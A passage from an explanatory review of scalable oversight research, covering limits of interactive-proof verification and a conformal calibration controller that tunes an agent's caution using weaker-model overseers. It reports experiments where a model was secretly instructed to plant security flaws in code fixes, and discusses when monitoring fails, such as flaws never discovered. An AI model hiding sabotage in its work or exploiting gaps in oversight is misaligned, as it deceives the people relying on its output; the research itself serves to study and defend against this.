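A proof that an output matches human judgement also doesn't show that the judgement is right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that both debate theory and the work of Chen and colleagues treat people's answers as correct by definition. If people consistently mistake one kind of insecure component for a secure one, an honest prover will repeat the mistake and the verifier will accept it.

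Inconsistent human answers and a model's imperfect predictions of them cause the opposite problem. The theory assumes that every question has one fixed answer that an honest prover can find. The verifier rejects a result after one mismatch, so an honest model that predicts human answers correctly 99% of the time would pass 100 checks with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. A rule that tolerated some mismatches would need more checks to distinguish an honest model that is wrong 1% of the time from a dishonest one that is wrong 5% of the time.

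Finally, the verifier needs a description of the task as a series of steps and questions, which nobody has for a task like "find a promising research idea". Chen and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could check a task that nobody knows how to describe in this way.

### Adjusting caution as an agent works

An interactive proof checks one claim at a time, but a company that runs an agent may want to limit how often the agent's actions go wrong over months of use. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses *conformal calibration* for this, adjusting a safety setting after every outcome so that the long-run rate of bad outcomes stays at or below a chosen target.

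At each step the agent considers several actions and scores how useful each would be. One of them is a safe *baseline*, such as doing nothing or asking a person. A group of overseers, which can be weaker models, also scores every action. The penalty for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for the baseline. The system then picks the action with the highest value of

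usefulness − λ × penalty

The number λ sets how cautious the system is. At zero the overseers have no influence, and if λ is high enough the system always picks the baseline. After each action, λ changes by

η × (loss − α)

where the loss is 1 for a bad outcome and 0 for a safe one, α is the target rate and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α at 5% and η at 0.3, a bad outcome raises λ by 0.285 and a safe one lowers it by 0.015. It therefore takes 19 safe actions to cancel the effect of one bad one, which is how the rate settles at one in 20.

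Let λ₀ be the starting value of λ and λ* the value at which the system always picks the baseline. Bad outcomes stop once λ reaches λ*, so λ can never rise much further. This limits how many bad outcomes can occur beyond the target. After *n* actions, their share is at most

α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1) / n

If λ₀ is 0, λ* is 3 and η is 0.3, the system can exceed its target by up to 11 bad outcomes. With a 5% target, up to 8.7% of outcomes can be bad over 300 actions, and up to 5.1% over 10,000.

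The long-run bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, and it doesn't require good overseers. If the overseers can hardly tell harmful actions from harmless ones, λ rises until the system mostly picks the baseline, which makes the agent less useful.

### Testing the controller on sabotaged code

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. For each, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes with different amounts of effort. Half the time, on average, the researchers secretly told the model to hide a security flaw in the most thorough fix. The quickest fix never contained a planted flaw and served as the baseline. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each reviewed the fixes alongside four random files from the project.

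| Setting | Fixes used that had a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the quickest fix | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough fix | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The actual rates followed the targets closely, as the theory predicts, but less closely in a text-adventure game where Claude Sonnet 4.5 could act unethically. With a 5% target, violations occurred on 6.2% of the game's steps, which the researchers attribute to stopping after only 100 steps.

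The practical benefit in the coding test was small. With the 5% target, the system solved seven more problems than it would have by always using the quickest fix, and it let through 15 planted flaws. A developer could have done almost as well without overseers by choosing the thorough fix at random for one problem in 11 and the quickest fix for the rest. That would also have let through flaws at a rate of about 5% and solved about 13.5% of the problems. However, the developer would need to know in advance how often the thorough fixes were sabotaged, whereas the controller adapts without this information. When the researchers raised the rate of sabotage from 20% to 80% partway through, the controller stayed within about two percentage points of its target, while a rival method based on majority votes went well above its target.

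The guarantee relies on two conditions that were easy to meet in the experiment. First, a harmless baseline must always be available, but doing nothing isn't always harmless. Second, someone must notice the bad outcomes. The researchers knew which fixes contained flaws because they had requested the flaws, but a company might discover a hidden flaw months later or never. Overman and Bayati prove that a limited delay in discovering flaws adds only a temporary error. Missed flaws are more serious because the controller never reacts to them.

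The controller also relaxes after every safe action, so an agent that behaves well gradually gets more freedom until something goes wrong. That suits a low-stakes setting, but Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. Even if the system starts at its most cautious setting (λ₀ = λ*) and the target is close to zero, the bound still allows one bad outcome, which could be the deletion of the shop's customer records and every backup.
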